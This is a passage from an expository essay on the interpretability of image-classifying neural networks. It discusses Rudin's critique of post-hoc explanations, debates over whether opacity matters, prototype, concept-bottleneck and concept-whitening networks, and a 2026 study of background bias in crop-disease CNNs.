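Most of the research on units doesn't produce explanations in Rudin's sense. The statement that unit 115 responds to beds describes part of the network and doesn't replace the network with another model. It can be incomplete without being false. Researchers can also test it by removing the unit from the network, as the MIT group did. Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept also concern the original network.

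A complete explanation could also be useful. Asking whether the chair and the background differ gives the same answers as running the two-unit contrast network, and is easier to understand. Rudin could accept this, because she says that a model with a completely faithful explanation would itself count as interpretable. The disagreement is then about how often researchers can find such explanations for networks already in use.

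This reply works less well for some newer methods. Sparse autoencoders and pruned circuits only approximate the original network, so Rudin's question about the remaining errors applies to both. An accurate but incomplete account can also be dangerous. Someone who checked only how Hesse and colleagues' corrected skin-lesion network treated the presence of a coloured patch would have described that correctly but missed that the network still relied on the patch's absence.

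Rudin is right that an account of a trained network can be true and still be too incomplete for deciding whether someone has cancer, and no published account of a large CNN is close to complete. But her argument is wrong if it means that every account of a trained network must be false.

### Whether opacity is the real problem

Lipton notes that human decision-makers have none of his three kinds of transparency, since nobody can work through the steps by which a doctor's brain reaches a diagnosis. If trusting a model just means being confident that it performs well, accuracy on suitable tests should be enough. He suggests that people ask for interpretability when they want something a test score doesn't measure, such as fairness, or reliability when conditions change.

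The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that opacity is often not the real problem, because people can pursue aims such as preventing discrimination by other means. A hospital could, for instance, test a network on X-rays from several kinds of machine without knowing what any unit does. Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that opacity does not in itself prevent scientists from gaining understanding from a model. She thinks the amount of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about matters more.

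Creel gives reasons to want transparency anyway. Some leading accounts of scientific explanation require people to identify the parts of a mechanism and the causal relations between them, which inputs and outputs alone don't reveal. Transparency also helps people find errors they have no independent way to detect. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected every second. Physicists have considered using deep learning to choose which ones to keep. If a network mistakenly discarded an unexpected kind of collision, the remaining data wouldn't reveal the error.

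Behavioural tests have a related weakness, because they reveal only the faults that somebody thinks to test for. A hospital that never considered the type of X-ray machine wouldn't test for it. Examining the network might reveal the problem even if nobody had suspected it, although somebody would still have to recognise what a unit for "portable" responds to. Krishnan's view seems right for ordinary uses where mistakes are minor and visible, but it is less convincing where they are rare, serious or hard to see.

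### Networks designed to be legible

Rudin's alternative for images is to build interpretability into the network. She describes a prototype network, which has an extra layer that stores parts of training pictures as typical examples of each class. For a new photograph, the network finds the parts most similar to each prototype and computes

score(class) = Σ w(j) · s(j)

where s(j) is the similarity to prototype j and w(j) is its weight. A photograph might match the prototypical head, throat and feathers of a clay-coloured sparrow with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. If the weights are all 1, the score for that species is 2.4. The network can show the user the three matching pairs of patches, and they aren't an imitation of its reasoning, because the prediction is this sum.

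Rudin, who helped to develop these networks, reports that they are harder to train than ordinary ones but about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. Their last step is decomposable, but the features they compare come from ordinary convolutional layers, which are as opaque as in any other CNN. Two patches can therefore count as similar for reasons that people don't see. Someone who looks at two sparrow heads will assume that the shape of the beak matters, when the network may be responding to the brightness of the sky behind them. This is a realistic possibility, since Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can use patterns invisible to people.

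A concept bottleneck network has named intermediate values. It first predicts a list of concepts, such as "yellow wing" and "hooked beak", and then computes the class from those predictions alone. Training requires pictures labeled with both the concepts and the class. A user who sees that the network has wrongly predicted a yellow wing can correct that value and see how the answer changes.

The loss in accuracy depends on the list of concepts. A network that used only two yes-or-no concepts could distinguish at most four classes, because two such concepts have only four combinations. Distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take at least ten, and many more in practice, because the concepts that people have words for don't divide the classes so neatly. If two species of bird differ only in something that isn't on the list, the network can't distinguish them.

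A network that identifies species from a list of concepts can still use information that isn't on the list. Suppose species A and B both have yellow wings and nothing else on the list separates them. The "yellow wing" unit should then have the value 1 for both. If its values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, training that rewards the correct species can lead to 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. Both values round to 1, so the concept appears to be predicted perfectly, but the next step can tell the species apart by checking whether the value is above 0.85. This is called leakage, because information that doesn't belong to the concept passes through the concept's unit.

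Because of leakage, the label "yellow wing: yes" is correct but misleading, since it doesn't show how the network chose the species. Correcting the unit's value can also cause an error, because setting it to exactly 1 for a bird of species B would make the network answer A. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would stop this kind of leakage, but the network would then confuse the two species. Some of a bottleneck network's accuracy may therefore come from information that its concepts don't describe.

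Concept whitening rearranges an existing layer. For a layer's values x with average μ, it computes

z = Q W (x − μ)

The matrix W makes the entries uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Q is a rotation, trained so that example pictures of each concept have high values on that concept's axis. In the layer that mixed lighting and size in two units, if the two factors are independent with variance 1, the units are already uncorrelated and W changes nothing. Given examples of bright chairs and large chairs, Q can then rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that each unit represents one factor.

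If W is invertible, neither step loses information, so in principle the network need not become less accurate. But concepts in real photographs are often correlated, and the axes must be uncorrelated. If the correlation between "bed" and "pillow" is 0.6, two uncorrelated axes can't match both concepts perfectly. With the error split equally, each axis can reach a correlation of at most 0.95 with its own concept. A more serious problem is that the labelled axes may be a small part of the layer. With 512 units and ten chosen concepts, the other 502 axes have no labels, and the later layers can still use them.

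### Looking for background bias in photographs of crops

Plant photographs are a practical test of whether labelled units can expose an unwanted shortcut. In one collection of plant disease photographs, a model given only eight background pixels from each image was right 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) report this result in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* and examine the units of networks with similar problems.

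Dalal and others had already found the bias by testing behaviour. They trained four kinds of CNN, including VGG-16, on whole photographs, then tested them on patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the four corners and the centre. Most patches showed little or nothing of the plant, although those from the centre sometimes showed some of it. On WeedCrop, a two-class dataset, the networks were right about 91% of the time.

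In the new study, researchers investigated what the hidden units respond to in these patches. They chose 50 units from each of three layers in each network and measured the edges, textures and other properties of every patch. A program then searched for a logical description that separated the patches that activated a unit strongly from those that activated it weakly. The researchers tested the descriptions on other patches. A description passed if the unit's values were significantly higher for patches that fitted it and the difference was at least medium in size, which means that, ignoring ties, a patch that fits has a higher value than one that doesn't at least about two-thirds of the time.

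Of 105,000 combinations of unit and type of measurement, 48,013 reached this test and 13,164 passed, or 27.4% of those tested. The average pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest. Descriptions based on edges and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of different widths and directions, passed most often. But the researchers tested these only in the middle layers, so it isn't clear how much of their success is due to the layer. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to choose which measurements to try in each layer.

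Dalal and colleagues then compared the pass rates with the bias in each collection, which they measured in percentage points above chance. The table adds the ratio to chance.

| Collection | Accuracy on patches | Chance | Points above chance | Times chance | Descriptions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50% | 41.1 | 1.8 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50% | 20.2 | 1.4 | 22.0% |
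| Cassava | 33.6% | 20% | 13.6 | 1.7 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 7.8 | 1.9 | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 28.0% |

They conclude that more bias doesn't mean more units with validated descriptions. The table supports this when bias is measured in points. When bias is measured as a ratio, the collections have almost the same order in bias as in pass rate, with only Cassava and OpenSprayer swapped. The ratio isn't a fair measure either, because its maximum is 2 for two classes and 102 for the Oxford flowers. Unequal class sizes also explain part of the accuracy on patches. With only five collections and no clearly right measure of bias, the relationship remains unclear.

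The researchers found that many units respond to measurable properties of patches that are mostly background, but they didn't remove any units or change any backgrounds, so the study doesn't establish that the networks use those units to name the crop or disease. The descriptions of these properties are also hard to use. For example, a description might say that a certain Gabor measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150, which doesn't tell a farmer whether the network is responding to soil, shadow or the camera.

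In this case the behavioural test found the problem and the descriptions of units added detail, which supports Krishnan's view. The descriptions could be more useful if they led to an experiment. Dalal and colleagues suggest changing or removing the background properties they identified and measuring whether the predictions change.
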